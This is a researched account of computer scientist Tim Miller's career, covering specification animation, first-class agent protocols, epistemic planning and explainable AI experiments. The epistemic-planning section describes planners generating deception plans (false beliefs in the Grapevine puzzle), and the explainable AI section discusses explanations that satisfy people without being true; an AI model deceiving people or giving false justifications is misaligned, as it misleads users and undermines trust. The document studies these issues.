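# Tim Miller: the career of an Australian researcher in human-centred artificial intelligence

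## Queensland and Liverpool, 2001 to 2007: software testing and the first work on agents

Tim Miller is an Australian computer scientist and Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Queensland in Brisbane. Most of his recent research is about how AI systems can help people make decisions. Much of it is in explainable AI, the study of how to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. He came to that subject fairly late. His first papers, from 2001, are about finding mistakes in software, and for some years after that he worked on how programs negotiate with each other.

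He took his doctorate in computer science at Queensland with a thesis dated 2005, by which time he had already started his next job. According to *Tim Miller*, a page in the bibliographic database CSAuthors, he was in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Liverpool from 2004 to 2007 and at the University of Melbourne from 2008 to 2023. At Melbourne he worked first on automated planning and the design of agents (programs that pursue goals by choosing their own actions in an environment), and later on explainable AI. He became a professor of computer science there and, according to the University of Queensland's *Professor Tim Miller*, founding co-director of the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics. In 2023 he returned to Queensland, where he holds his present chair.

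### Testing a specification before there is a program

A formal specification is a mathematically precise statement of what a program must do, separate from the program's code. For a lending library, it might require that no book be on loan to two people at once, but leave the programmer to decide how to store the loans. Programmers can then check their code against the specification. But the person who writes the specification can also make mistakes. If it is wrong, a program can match it exactly and still do the wrong thing, and testing the code against the specification will not reveal the error.

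Miller worked on this problem with Paul Strooper, a software-testing researcher at Queensland. Researchers had traditionally treated formal methods and testing as rivals, and the view that the two complement each other was still fairly new in 2009, according to *Using formal specifications to support testing*, a survey by Hierons, Bogdanov and colleagues (2009). Miller and Strooper were early supporters of combining the two. They wanted to test the specification itself, much as one tests a program.

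To do that, one has to run the specification. An animator is a tool that interprets and executes a specification, so that people can try an operation and see the result. Miller and Strooper (2001), in *Combining the animation and testing of abstract data types*, give two reasons why this is useful. It produces concrete examples of behaviour, in which errors are easier to spot than in formulas. With a suitable interface, it also lets people who cannot read the notation work with the specification. The second reason seems important, since the person who knows what the software is for (a librarian, say) usually doesn't know set theory. Miller and Strooper's tool, Peach, animated a specification and also tested an implementation of it. It dealt with abstract data types, which programmers define by the operations they allow, leaving open how the machine stores the data.

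Somebody who clicks around in an animator will try the obvious things and miss others. To decide which examples to run, Miller and Strooper used a testgraph, a directed graph (dots joined by arrows) that partly models the states of the thing under test. *Publications Paul Strooper* lists testgraph work with Daniel Hoffman going back to the mid-1990s. Kumar (1995), a master's thesis that Hoffman supervised at the University of Victoria in Canada, already defines a testgraph as a partial model of the state-transition graph of the class being tested. Hoffman's group used such graphs to test C++ code, while Miller and Strooper applied the same graph to the specification first.

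For example, a container that can hold up to three different items from a stock of ten has 176 possible contents (one way of being empty, 10 ways of holding one item, 45 of holding two and 120 of holding three). The tester draws a graph with three dots, for empty, part-full and full, rather than 176. The arrows between them stand for adding an item to go from empty to part-full, adding more to reach full, removing one to return to part-full, and removing the rest to return to empty. A program can then walk the graph and turn each arrow into actual operations. The shortest walk that uses every arrow goes from empty up to full and back, and at each stop the tester can attach checks, such as "the container now holds three items" or "a request to add another must fail".

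Suppose the specification's writer meant to allow a new item whenever the container holds fewer than three, but wrote "three or fewer". When the walk reaches the full state, the check tries to add a fourth item and the animator allows it, which reveals the mistake before anyone has written any of the program.

Once the author has repaired the specification and a programmer has written the code, the tester can use the same graph to check that the code conforms to the specification. Miller and Strooper (2004) describe this step in *A case study in specification and implementation testing*, in which the sequences that tested the specification are run again on the implementation. If the programmer forgot to lower the count when an item is removed, the test will reveal the error because the specification will have two items in the container while the program still reports three. The tester has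 to design the sequences only once, which is probably the method's most practical advantage, since formal specification has a reputation for taking a lot of effort.

By 2002 the two had found that the framework could effectively animate small to medium-sized specifications and revealed a significant number of problems in them. This was their own experience with their own tool, and it didn't settle whether the framework would work on large specifications. They continued with case studies, the last of which appeared in a journal in 2012, long after Miller had moved to other subjects. In 2004 they wrote a paper with Roger Duke on teaching specification and testing together, for a symposium on teaching formal methods in Ghent. Miller's 2005 doctoral thesis was titled *Using specification animation to support specification testing and software testing*.

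Miller and Strooper stated the limit of this method in the title of another 2001 paper, "Animation can show only the presence of errors, never their absence", which adapts a well-known remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra about testing programs. In the container example, the walk always adds three different items, so it will pass even if the specification goes wrong when somebody adds the same item twice. A tester who thinks of this case can add an arrow for it, but the testgraph is only a partial model and helps only with the cases somebody thought to include. Proof can do better for any property that can be stated exactly, but an animation might show the librarian whether that property was the right one to ask for, which a proof will not do.

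### Protocols that agents can read

At Liverpool, Miller applied formal specification to multi-agent systems, in which several agents cooperate, compete or negotiate. For example, the agents might be programs that bid against each other for goods on behalf of their owners. One of his first papers on the subject, from 2005, is about specifying such systems in TCOZ, a notation that combines a specification language with a process algebra. His main work at Liverpool was with Peter McBurney, a computer scientist there who had already published with Simon Parsons on dialogue games, which are formal rules for conversations between agents.

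Software agents need an interaction protocol to trade with each other, a set of rules for which messages they may exchange, in what order and with what consequences. Usually, human designers wrote the protocol and programmers built it into the code of every agent. Miller and McBurney criticised this practice in *Using Constraints and Process Algebra for Specification of First-Class Agent Interaction Protocols*, which they presented at a workshop in 2006. They argued that any change to the protocol requires changing every agent that uses it. They also objected that agents can use only the protocols their programmers knew about, although they are supposed to be intelligent and adaptive, and that they cannot combine simple protocols into more complex ones while the system is running.

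Their alternative was a framework called RASA, in which a protocol is a separate document inside the system that agents read at runtime. They called such protocols "first-class", a term from programming language theory for something that a program can name, pass around and manipulate. McGinnis and Miller's 2007 comparison, *Amongst First-Class Protocols*, sets out what a language must offer for its protocols to count as first-class. The language must be formal, to avoid ambiguity. The protocol itself must give the meaning of the messages, because an agent could not otherwise interpret a message it did not know. Agents must be able to inspect the protocol, reason about it, and compose new first-class protocols at runtime.

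RASA does this in two layers. The first is a process algebra, a small notation for the order in which things happen. A semicolon means "and then", and the sign ∪ means "or". Miller and McBurney's own example is a buyer who makes an offer that the seller accepts or refuses, and its order of messages fits on one line:

Buy = Bid ; (Accept ∪ Reject)

The second layer consists of constraints, statements that limit the values something can have, such as "the price of this item is 10". Each message has one constraint that must hold before an agent may send it and another that holds afterwards. The system keeps a record of the current state, here the current price, and updates it after every message.

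| Message | Allowed when | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Bid (buyer to seller) | the thing on offer is a genuine item | none |
| Accept (seller to buyer) | the offer is higher than the current price | the offer becomes the current price |
| Reject (seller to buyer) | the offer is equal to or lower than the current price | none |

If the current price is 0 and the buyer offers 5, the seller may accept but may not reject the offer, because 5 is more than 0. The price then becomes 5. If the buyer next offers 4, the seller may only reject it, and the price stays at 5. If the buyer then offers 8, the seller may accept, and the constraints rule out a rejection. The line of process algebra alone would allow the seller to reject the 8, because it contains nothing about prices.

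Because the buyer can read the rules, it can work out before sending anything that an offer of 5 or less is now pointless. Miller and McBurney picture a protocol as a tree, in which every path from the root to a leaf is one way the conversation could go. An agent can calculate where each path ends and pick the message that best serves its goals, although it has to recalculate whenever the other side replies. The rules also become much easier to change. If the seller wants each offer to beat the current price by at least 2, someone changes the conditions for Accept and Reject, which are in the same document, and agents that can read it adjust.

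Miller and McBurney had the highest hopes for composition. In RASA a single message is already a complete protocol, so the symbols that join two messages can also join two whole protocols. An English auction, for example, is an opening, then any number of rounds of Buy, then a declaration that there is or is not a winner. They imagined agents that search a library of protocols for one that suits them and build their own if none does. In one of their examples, a clever agent wants to buy an item from a dim one and sell it back at a profit. If it proposes the purchase first and the resale later, the dim agent may refuse the resale and leave it with the item. If it proposes "Buy, and then Buy again with the roles swapped" as a single protocol and the dim agent agrees, the dim agent has to bid for the item it has just sold. They admit that an agent would have to be highly intelligent to think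 of this.

Other researchers had built languages with similar aims. Pınar Yolum and Munindar Singh used the Event Calculus, a logic of events and times, in which "a comes before b" takes three statements: a happens at one time, b at another, and the first time is earlier than the second. In RASA it is written "a; b". McGinnis and Miller think the step-by-step style is closer to how people think about conversations, and they cite recipes and installation instructions as examples. It also lets the agent list the possible conversations by walking through the tree, which is easier than solving for them, as it would have to with a logical language.

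McGinnis and Miller grant that the logical style can be more concise when there are few rules about the order of messages. If the only rule for three messages, a, b and c, is that b comes before c, a logical language needs to state just that rule. A process algebra would probably have to spell out all three permitted orders, and the list grows quickly with more messages. They don't say which style is better overall, but they recommend the algebraic approach where composition at runtime is important. One should perhaps give this recommendation slightly less weight, because Miller had designed RASA and McGinnis had written a doctoral thesis on composing protocols in LCC, the closest relative of RASA and an influence on it. They also based their arguments about readability on examples and did not test either style with designers.

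### What RASA left open

Joining two sound protocols can produce an unsound one. Suppose a designer puts a payment step after Buy, and the buyer may pay only when the current price equals the buyer's offer. If the price is 5 and the seller has just rejected an offer of 4, the buyer is not allowed to pay, the protocol contains no other message, and the conversation cannot continue, even though neither side has broken a rule. The 2006 paper already noted this danger, and Miller and McBurney (2008) examined it in full in *On Illegal Composition of First-Class Agent Interaction Protocols*. They define an illegal protocol as one that can fail during execution through no fault of the participants, and they give proof obligations, which are statements one must prove to show that a composition is legal. In the simple case of one protocol after another, one must prove that however the first ends,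 at least one opening message of the second is allowed. In the payment example, the designer could satisfy this by adding a branch in which the buyer walks away.

A designer or an agent can use this to determine what to prove. The proof still takes work, and an agent that composes protocols at run time has to do that work at run time too.

Other problems were less mathematical. Before two agents can use a protocol they have to agree on which one, and that is itself a negotiation, which seems to need its own protocol. Miller and McBurney did not think a general solution was possible, because so much depends on the system. Some agents will insist on their own protocol, and some systems require a particular one as a condition of entry. RASA also assumes that the agents share an ontology, a common set of definitions for the terms in the constraints, so part of what they must agree on in advance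 is now the vocabulary instead of the protocol. RASA does not fix a constraint language, which makes it flexible, but McGinnis and Miller acknowledge that it is hard to build tools for a language when half of it is left to the user.

Dynamic protocols also raise questions of trust, such as who may change a protocol that others rely on. McGinnis and Miller call them "a leap that few system designers are brave enough to take", and the designers' caution is understandable, since a rigid protocol is at least predictable. In 2006, RASA had a precise language and worked examples, but its prototype was still being planned. A first application followed in 2007, when Miller, McBurney, McGinnis and Kostas Stathis used RASA to coordinate agents and web services in scientific workflows.

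In the same year Miller and McBurney worked on a logic that agents could use to reason about and annotate protocols, in *Executable Logic for Reasoning and Annotation of First-Class Agent Interaction Protocols*. With the mathematician Mark Johnson, they also tried to supply a formal mathematical theory of what a protocol is. In *Modelling Multi-Agent Interaction Protocols Using Categories Enriched over Pointed Sets*, the three observe that the field had plenty of protocols and languages for writing them, but no such theory. Miller kept working with McBurney after he left for Melbourne in 2008, and in 2013 they published a method for storing protocols in libraries so that agents can find the one they need.

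## Melbourne, 2008 to 2016: designing agent systems and planning with beliefs

Miller moved to Melbourne in 2008 and rose to associate professor of computer science, the title listed in his author profile at The Conversation. He remained interested in finding mistakes early. In 2010, for example, he published work with Lin Padgham and John Thangarajah on coverage criteria for agent interactions, which are rules for deciding when tests have exercised enough of a system. But most of his new work in these years was about people. He studied how to find out what people want from a system before anyone builds it with one group, and worked with another on software that can plan around what others believe.

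### Goals that stay vague on purpose

Leon Sterling was the senior figure in the requirements work. According to his *CV*, he received his doctorate in mathematics from the Australian National University in 1981, worked in Edinburgh, Israel and Cleveland, and returned to Melbourne as a professor of computer science in 1995. He was known for *The Art of Prolog*, a textbook on logic programming written with Ehud Shapiro. He had also published on animating specifications, the subject of Miller's thesis, in 1996 and 2000. In 2009 Sterling and Kuldar Taveter published *The Art of Agent-Oriented Modeling*, and in 2010 he left for Swinburne University of Technology, also in Melbourne, as a dean. He and Miller kept writing papers together for years afterwards.

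The other regular members, Sonja Pedell, Frank Vetere and Steve Howard, came from human-computer interaction, where researchers often visit people at home and watch what they do. They used goal models to convey what they had seen to software engineers.

A goal model is a diagram of what a system is for. Suppose a team wants to build something that lets grandparents play with grandchildren who live far away. The roles are grandparent and grandchild. The main goal is "play together", with smaller goals below it such as "show an object" and "take turns". A quality goal describes how a goal should be achieved, so the team might attach "having fun" to "play together". The diagram contains no screens, databases or messages, so a grandmother can read it and point out if something is missing.

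The Melbourne group left goals such as "having fun" vague because the vagueness gave families and designers something to talk about. Engineers normally replace such a phrase with a requirement they can test, such as "each session lasts at least ten minutes". But a session could meet that requirement without being fun, for example if a child stayed on a call only because his grandfather begged him not to hang up. Choosing a number in the first week would also have ended the discussion before anyone knew what fun meant in that household. Jeni Paay, Pedell, Sterling, Vetere and Howard published "The Benefit of Ambiguity in Understanding Goals in Requirements Modelling" in 2011. Miller co-wrote related papers, including "Having fun at home" in 2009 and a 2012 journal article on what the group called motivational modelling.

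A programmer can't write code for "fun", so somebody eventually has to decide what it means. If the diagram doesn't settle this, the programmer will, probably without asking the family. The group partly addressed the problem by linking the open goals to evidence from fieldwork, so that a designer who wondered what "having fun" meant could go back to what families had said and done. This makes the decision better informed, but it still requires judgement.

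A different criticism came up at a 2010 workshop in Toronto where Miller, Pedell, Sterling and Bin Lu presented a paper on engaging stakeholders. In the proceedings, *The Eleventh International Workshop on Agent Oriented Software Engineering* (2010), Christian Detweiler, Koen Hindriks and Catholijn Jonker argue that moral values get lost among the "soft-goals" of Tropos, another method for designing agent systems. Soft-goals are much like quality goals. It is a pity if a conference system fails to raise the quality of the conference, but it is wrong if the system exposes the identity of an anonymous reviewer, and the difference is lost in a diagram that draws both concerns as soft-goals. They were not writing about the Melbourne models, but I think the criticism applies to those too, because "private" and "fun" would look the same in them.

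Later the group added people's feelings to the models. In 2015 Miller, Pedell, Sterling and three others published a case study of emergency alarms with a button that older people can press after a fall. People may not wear an alarm, even one that works perfectly, if it makes them feel old. The models therefore recorded how people wanted to feel, for instance safe or independent, separately from the qualities of the device.

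### The aircraft turnaround simulator

Miller, Lu, Sterling, Ghassan Beydoun and Taveter worked with an industry partner to examine whether a method that works for the researchers who invented it also works for other people. *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* published the study in 2014. The system was a simulator of aircraft turnaround, the work that has to be done between an aircraft's arrival at the gate and its next departure. Turnaround suits agents well because separate crews unload, clean, refuel and board the aircraft, and they often have to wait for each other.

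The researchers and their partner had run into two problems with agent-oriented requirements. There was no systematic method for turning conversations with stakeholders into models, and nobody had specified which documents the work should produce. The study provided a procedure for deriving the models and defined a complete requirements package.

To evaluate the package, the team had three independent people each design and implement a prototype of the simulator from it, and compared the results. If the requirements had been ambiguous or incomplete, the three would presumably have filled the gaps differently. The team concluded that the approach delivered correct, complete and consistent requirements that satisfied the stakeholders, and that others could use it repeatedly to produce designs and programs. The test was stronger than most modelling methods get, since the people building the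 prototypes had only the package to work from. But it involved only three people, and because they all used the same kind of package, the comparison can't show whether a conventional one would have worked as well.

### Liz Sonenberg and the work on other minds

Miller's longest collaboration at Melbourne was with Liz Sonenberg, who studies how software agents and people reason about each other and work together. She took her first degree and doctorate at Monash University and a graduate diploma at Melbourne, according to the University of Melbourne's *Prof Liz Sonenberg*, and is now an emeritus professor in its School of Computing and Information Systems. She was also a pro vice-chancellor there. She was researching agents at Melbourne well before Miller arrived, and published on information agents with Sterling and Seng Loke in 1999. In 2020 she received an Australasian AI Award for her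 distinguished research contribution.

Sonenberg's first papers with Miller came out in 2014. One shares its title, "Foundations of Human-Agent Collaboration: Situation-Relevant Information Sharing", with the Australian Research Council grant that helped fund the work. Their colleagues on it included Adrian Pearce, a planning researcher at Melbourne, and Christian Muise and Paolo Felli, who were also there at the time. After the planning papers, Miller and Sonenberg ran experiments on explanation and then worked on hypothesis-driven decision support. They were still publishing together in 2025, on explanations for tactical decisions and on a tool for assessing whether people can act on the explanations they get.

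The early papers start from the problem of planning with nested beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes. For example, Larry and Moe have agreed to assemble something together, and Larry starts early without telling Moe. Larry now believes that Moe believes the work hasn't begun, so a sensible plan for Larry includes telling him. To produce that plan, a program has to represent what Larry believes about Moe's beliefs. Automated planning that involves nested beliefs is called epistemic planning.

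Classical planners have no built-in way to represent beliefs. A classical planner takes a list of facts that hold at the start, such as "the door is open", a set of actions with conditions and effects, and a goal, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Logicians had a much richer framework for beliefs, but Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that planning in it is undecidable in general, which means that no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists.

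### Turning beliefs into plain facts

*Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States*, a 2015 conference paper by Muise, Belle, Miller, Sonenberg, Pearce, Felli and one other author, describes a faster method that gives up some of that richness. The method turns each nested belief into a single fact. "Ann believes that Ben believes the secret" becomes one label, which is either on the planner's list or not, just like "the door is open". This allowed people to use an existing planner, Fast Downward.

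The list has to be finite, so the designer limits how deeply beliefs can nest. For example, an outside observer's point of view might be used to plan for two agents, Ann and Ben, with one secret and a limit of two. Two statements describe the secret itself, one saying it is true and the other that it is false. Each can follow any of four openings: "Ann believes that", "Ann does not believe that", and the same two for Ben. This gives eight statements about beliefs, and putting the four openings in front of those eight gives 32 more.

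| Depth | Example | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secret is true | 2 |
| 1 | Ann believes that the secret is true | 8 |
| 2 | Ben believes that Ann does not believe that the secret is true | 32 |
| Total | | 42 |

Half of the 32 are about people's beliefs about their own beliefs. In the logic that the paper uses, "Ann believes that Ann believes the secret" means the same as "Ann believes the secret", so one could drop these 16 and keep 26 facts. In general, for *n* agents and a limit of *d*, the full count for each proposition is

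2 × (1 + 2*n* + (2*n*)² + … + (2*n*)^*d*)

With three agents and a limit of three, this comes to 518 facts for each proposition. One of the paper's test problems has five such propositions, so it has 2,590 facts.

The planner does not interpret the labels. If Ann tells Ben the secret and the planner adds only "Ben believes that the secret is true", the list might still contain "Ben believes that the secret is false". Muise and colleagues prevent this by giving every action extra effects before planning starts. The person writing the problem states one effect of telling, that Ben believes the secret is true. The translation program then adds "Ben does not believe that the secret is false" and deletes the two facts that contradict these. If the writer has specified that people in the room notice what happens there, and Ann is in the room, the program also adds "Ann believes that Ben believes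 the secret". Given that last fact as its goal, a planner will find the one-step plan "Ann tells Ben" without reasoning about belief.

The translation needs a separate rule for when an agent is unsure. Suppose Ben accepts the secret only if he believes that Ann is trustworthy, and he isn't sure whether she is. He shouldn't start to believe the secret, but he shouldn't stay certain that it is false either, so the translation deletes his belief that it is false without adding a new one.

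Because the method represents beliefs, which can be false, it can also plan deception. In a puzzle called Grapevine, agents move between rooms and announce secrets. Only agents in the same room hear a secret, but everyone sees who moves where. In a version with three agents, Ann, Ben and Cat, the goal is for Ann to believe Ben's secret while Ben believes that she doesn't. Ann leaves the room, Ben announces his secret to Cat, and Cat follows Ann and repeats it. Ben sees both women leave but doesn't hear Cat repeat the secret, so his belief about Ann is false. Sonenberg later held a research grant on a computational theory of strategic deception.

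### What the translation leaves out

The depth limit rules out more deeply nested beliefs. With a limit of two, the list has no entry for "Ann believes that Ben believes that Ann believes the secret". Common knowledge would need an infinite list, because everybody must know something, know that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

The ban on disjunction, on beliefs that contain an "or", is more serious. Ann may believe that Ben has made up his mind about the secret without knowing what he decided. She then believes that "Ben believes it is true or Ben believes it is false", which none of the 42 facts expresses. The planner also cannot represent Ben's belief that the key is in the kitchen or the hall. Such beliefs are common, and much conversation consists of resolving them.

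The ban on disjunction also makes the method fast. If Ben believes "kitchen or hall" and then learns "not the kitchen", together these beliefs imply a third, "hall", and a program would have to keep looking for such combinations. Without disjunction, consistent beliefs never combine to give anything new, so the translation program can work out what follows from each belief separately, once, before the planner runs.

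Other researchers accepted different limits. In the same year, Kominis and Geffner (2015) also compiled multi-agent problems into classical planning in *Beliefs In Multiagent Planning*. Their version can handle disjunction, but it assumes that all the agents start with common knowledge and that everyone knows the effects of every action, which makes Ben's mistake about Ann impossible. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2018) criticised the whole compilation approach in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change*, objecting that existing planners produced only fixed sequences of actions, were restricted to public actions and could not handle disjunctive beliefs. The objection about public actions doesn't fit the Melbourne planner, since private announcements were one of its main attractions, but the other two did apply to the 2015 version. Their own planner, MEPK,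 accepts arbitrary formulas about belief.

### The 2022 version

*Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021), the full account of the method, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. It allows plans that branch. Ann can ask Ben a yes/no question, and the plan specifies what to do after either answer. The designer can also mark some facts, such as the layout of a building, as always known to everybody, so that the translation doesn't generate beliefs about them. The method still excludes disjunction. The three-agent problem at depth three has 558 facts, compared with 2,590 in 2015, although the puzzle had changed a little.

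Planning became much slower as beliefs were nested more deeply. In a puzzle called Corridor, with three agents, the whole process took 0.13 seconds at depth one, 0.82 seconds at depth three and 59 seconds at depth five. With five agents at depth five, there were 222,262 facts, the translation took almost half an hour, and the planner then ran out of memory. With seven agents, even the translation failed. Muise and colleagues say that most of the interesting uses they have found need a depth of only one or two. This seems plausible, as people also lose track at about "she thinks that he thinks that she thinks".

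At those depths the method did well. It found a 17-step plan for a Grapevine problem with eight agents and eight goals at depth two in just under ten minutes, while the older planner ran out of time. In a four-agent problem, replacing the old planner with a newer one cut the search from 216 seconds to about two. The speedup required no change to the treatment of belief, which is an advantage of using a general-purpose planner that other people keep improving.

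On a four-agent Grapevine problem with four goals at depth two, the Melbourne planner took 9 seconds and a rival planner, EFP2.0, took 3,413. Much of that gap came from facts irrelevant to the goal. When the researchers removed these by hand, EFP2.0 took only 14 seconds, and on the version with two goals it was faster than the Melbourne planner, taking 0.9 seconds against 9.3. EFP2.0 can also represent disjunction, and greater depth barely slows it down.

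MEPK ran out of memory on the smallest Grapevine problem, which the Melbourne planner solved in under a second. Muise and colleagues say that this was not a fair test. Their description of the problem takes fewer than 100 lines, but MEPK cannot make some of the inferences that their planner makes automatically. Writing these out for MEPK produced a description of more than 12,000 lines.

### What to tell a teammate

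The journal version also includes search-and-rescue problems from work by the researcher Alshehri. Agents look for survivors in a group of rooms, bring them to a medical area, and decide what to tell each other. In one scenario only a commander needs to know where the survivors are, while in another every agent must believe that every other agent knows. The planner treats a message as an action with a cost and an effect on somebody's beliefs, so it includes one only when the plan needs it. The longest plan, for four agents in a building with blocked routes, had 73 steps and took nine seconds to find.

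Muise and colleagues give two reasons for agents not to tell each other everything. A message may reveal the sender's position to an enemy, and some members of the team may be people, who are easily overwhelmed.

Miller had already studied this experimentally with Sirui Li and Weixing Sun in a 2015 workshop paper, "Communication in Human-Agent Teams for Tasks with Joint Action". They used Blocks World for Teams, a simulated task in which a team fetches coloured blocks from rooms, and added actions that two team members must carry out together. Teams made up only of programs did better when they shared both their beliefs and their goals, with goals contributing more. In teams that included a person, it was more effective for the agents to communicate only their goals. The beliefs were presumably just as accurate when the listener was human, but they gave the person more to read while working.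 An epistemic planner can work out that a message will give a person a certain belief, but Miller had to study people to learn whether they wanted the information, because the planner can't determine that.

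## Melbourne, 2017 to 2023: explainable AI and the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics

In 2017 Miller turned to explainable AI, again asking what people want to be told. Researchers had worked on explanation for expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s, and had recently returned to it because machine learning was producing programs whose decisions even their makers struggled to explain. They had plenty of methods for generating explanations, but Miller doubted that many researchers had looked at how people explain things to each other.

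### Explanations that suit the researcher

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) warned in *Explainable AI* that most AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. Piers Howe came from Melbourne's school of psychological sciences. An engineer who built a loan-scoring program may like a chart of its forty most influential variables, but the applicant will probably get nothing from it. The paper's subtitle, "Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum", comes from a book by Alan Cooper, which argued that software is often hard to use because programmers make the design decisions and design for people like themselves.

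To check their suspicion, they went through a reading list of 23 articles that the organisers of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI had compiled from the community's suggestions. They set aside one, a survey of psychological research, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic. Five of the 17 cited social science research on how people explain things, and in one more case they couldn't find the reference. Only one of the five, a survey, based a method on that research. Fourteen of the 17 had a method to evaluate, and four of those used data from human behaviour, but none of these four cited the social science.

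The three called the survey "merely illustrative", and it was very small and strictly scored. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues' well-known method for explaining classifiers scored zero for social science, although they had run a series of experiments with people and Miller's group thought the work remarkable. But the result is more convincing than it would have been if Miller's group had chosen the list themselves. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) used the survey to illustrate how far machine learning's meaning of "explanation" had drifted from that of law, philosophy and the social sciences.

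Miller was still making the case in July 2021, in a talk for the US National Academies. In *Explainable AI*, Miller (2021) quotes a field study in which a robot's science team had more trouble understanding why it made particular decisions than exactly what it was doing.

### What people want when they ask why

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for computer scientists, few of whom had time to read so much work on explanation. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review in 2019. A refused loan can illustrate its main findings.

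Suppose Dana asks a bank for $20,000 and its program turns her down. She earns $70,000, owes $9,000 on a credit card and started her job four months ago. Her colleague Sam has the same salary and card debt, and he got his loan. When Dana asks why the bank refused her, she probably means "why me and not Sam?", and the answer is that Sam has been in his job for six years. Her card debt may have counted heavily against her, but it counted equally against Sam, so it can't explain the difference. If she were comparing the refusal with a loan the bank gave her two years ago, before she ran up the debt, the debt might be the right answer.

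Explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than a particular alternative, which Miller calls the foil. People seldom state the foil, so a program has to infer it. But contrast can also save work because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out, one can answer a contrastive question by finding the difference between two cases, without knowing all the causes of either.

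People also expect an explanation to include only some of the causes. The bank's program may weigh thirty facts about Dana, each with its own causes, and a complete account would be too long for anyone to listen to. Human explainers pick one or two causes, and they predictably favour those that are close to the event, unusual or within somebody's control. A loan officer would mention Dana's new job sooner than interest rates, even if the rates mattered just as much.

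Miller also wrote that "probabilities probably don't matter", which overstates his view. He immediately acknowledged that truth and likelihood are important, but argued that a statistic rarely satisfies people unless a cause comes with it. If the bank tells Dana that 20% of applicants like her fail to repay, she learns which group the program put her in but not why that group is risky. If the bank adds that people in new jobs are more likely to lose them, she also learns a cause of the risk.

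Finally, explanations are social. They are part of a conversation, and a good explainer fits them to what the listener already believes. A loan officer who thinks Dana knows about the effect of her card debt can skip it and start with the job. For this the officer needs a belief about Dana's beliefs, which is just what Miller's planners represented. Dana can also reply. The review has an imaginary conversation about a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders, in which the user asks why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, hears that the animal has eight legs, and objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. (The program can only classify arthropods.)

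### Satisfying explanations and true ones

It isn't obvious that machines should copy human explanations. In 2017 the AI researcher Peter Norvig told an audience in Sydney that people make a decision first and generate an explanation when somebody asks, and that this "may not be the true explanation". Peng (2017) quotes the remark in *The Machines Learn But We Don't* and finds that part of it reasonable. Norvig was not answering Miller, but the objection applies to Miller too, since a program that explained itself as people do might also produce explanations after the fact that aren't true.

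Some of the research Miller recommended makes this worse. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people disproportionately prefer simple explanations to more likely ones. Many systems also use a black box to make the decision and a second, more transparent model that is supposed to show why. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) describes this arrangement. If the two models differ, Dana could get a clear and satisfying reason that had nothing to do with her refusal.

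Miller's review partly answers this objection, because its findings are mostly about which of the actual causes to mention, and they don't justify inventing one. The 2017 paper is harder to defend. It suggests that simpler explanations may be more useful if the main goal is to establish trust, and a bank could use that advice to win trust in a bad program. One can test for this danger by checking whether people who have heard an explanation can predict what the program will do next, since an explanation that merely pleases them shouldn't help much with that.

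### The StarCraft experiment

Miller received funding for such tests in November 2018, when the Australian Research Council approved A$380,000 for project DP190103414, according to its official grant record, *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (2018). The project was due to end in December 2021, but the council extended it to December 2022. It aimed to produce validated methods for explaining AI decisions to people, which were expected to improve their understanding of the decisions and their trust in them. The University of Melbourne's *Explainable artificial intelligence* names Miller as leader of the wider research effort and lists Sonenberg, Vetere, Eduardo Velloso, Mor Vered and Ronal Singh as staff. The Defence Science and Technology Group and Microsoft Research also helped fund this wider effort.

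One of the doctoral students, Prashan Madumal, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), a paper that Madumal, Miller and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, describes a way to explain such a program. They used an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, raise armies and attack each other.

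The method starts from a diagram of causes. For example, workers make supply depots possible, depots and barracks help to enlarge the army, and the army destroys enemy units and buildings. The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and the program learns the strength of each one from the agent's experience in training. Suppose the agent has two barracks and one supply depot, it builds another depot, and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The program follows the arrows from both actions and calculates the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, which in this case include having three depots. It then gives the explanation that more depots are desirable because the agent's goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

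The program applies two of the review's findings. Its answer mentions only what differs between the actual situation and the imagined one, and when a chain of causes is long, it gives only the first and last links.

Before showing anyone the explanations, the researchers checked whether the causal model could predict the agent's next action. It was right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements it could not handle. Its explanations of the robot's actions might therefore have been wrong even if they sounded as sensible as those for StarCraft II.

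They then recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon's crowd-working site and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. Three of the groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action, and each got a different kind of answer. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know".

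| What participants got | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Game clips only | 8.53 |
| Clips and a list of relevant variables, an older method | 8.97 |
| Clips and causal explanations with extra detail | 10.20 |
| Clips and the simpler causal explanations | 10.90 |

People who got the simpler causal explanations predicted about five and a half of the eight actions correctly, compared with a little over four for those who saw only the clips. They did better than both the clips-only group and the group given the older method's explanations, and both differences were statistically significant. People who got the detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than either of those groups. This fits the idea that people want a selection of causes rather than all of them, but the difference between the two causal versions was small enough to be chance.

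Participants also rated the simpler causal explanations as more complete, more satisfying and better in their level of detail than the older method's. Their ratings of whether the explanations helped them understand did not differ significantly, even though their predictions did. These ratings were therefore a poor measure of how much people had understood, and an experiment that relied on ratings would not have detected the main benefit.

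The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggested that trust might need more interaction, or that "perhaps our RL agent is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was untrustworthy, the result is a good one, because explanations should not make people trust a bad player.

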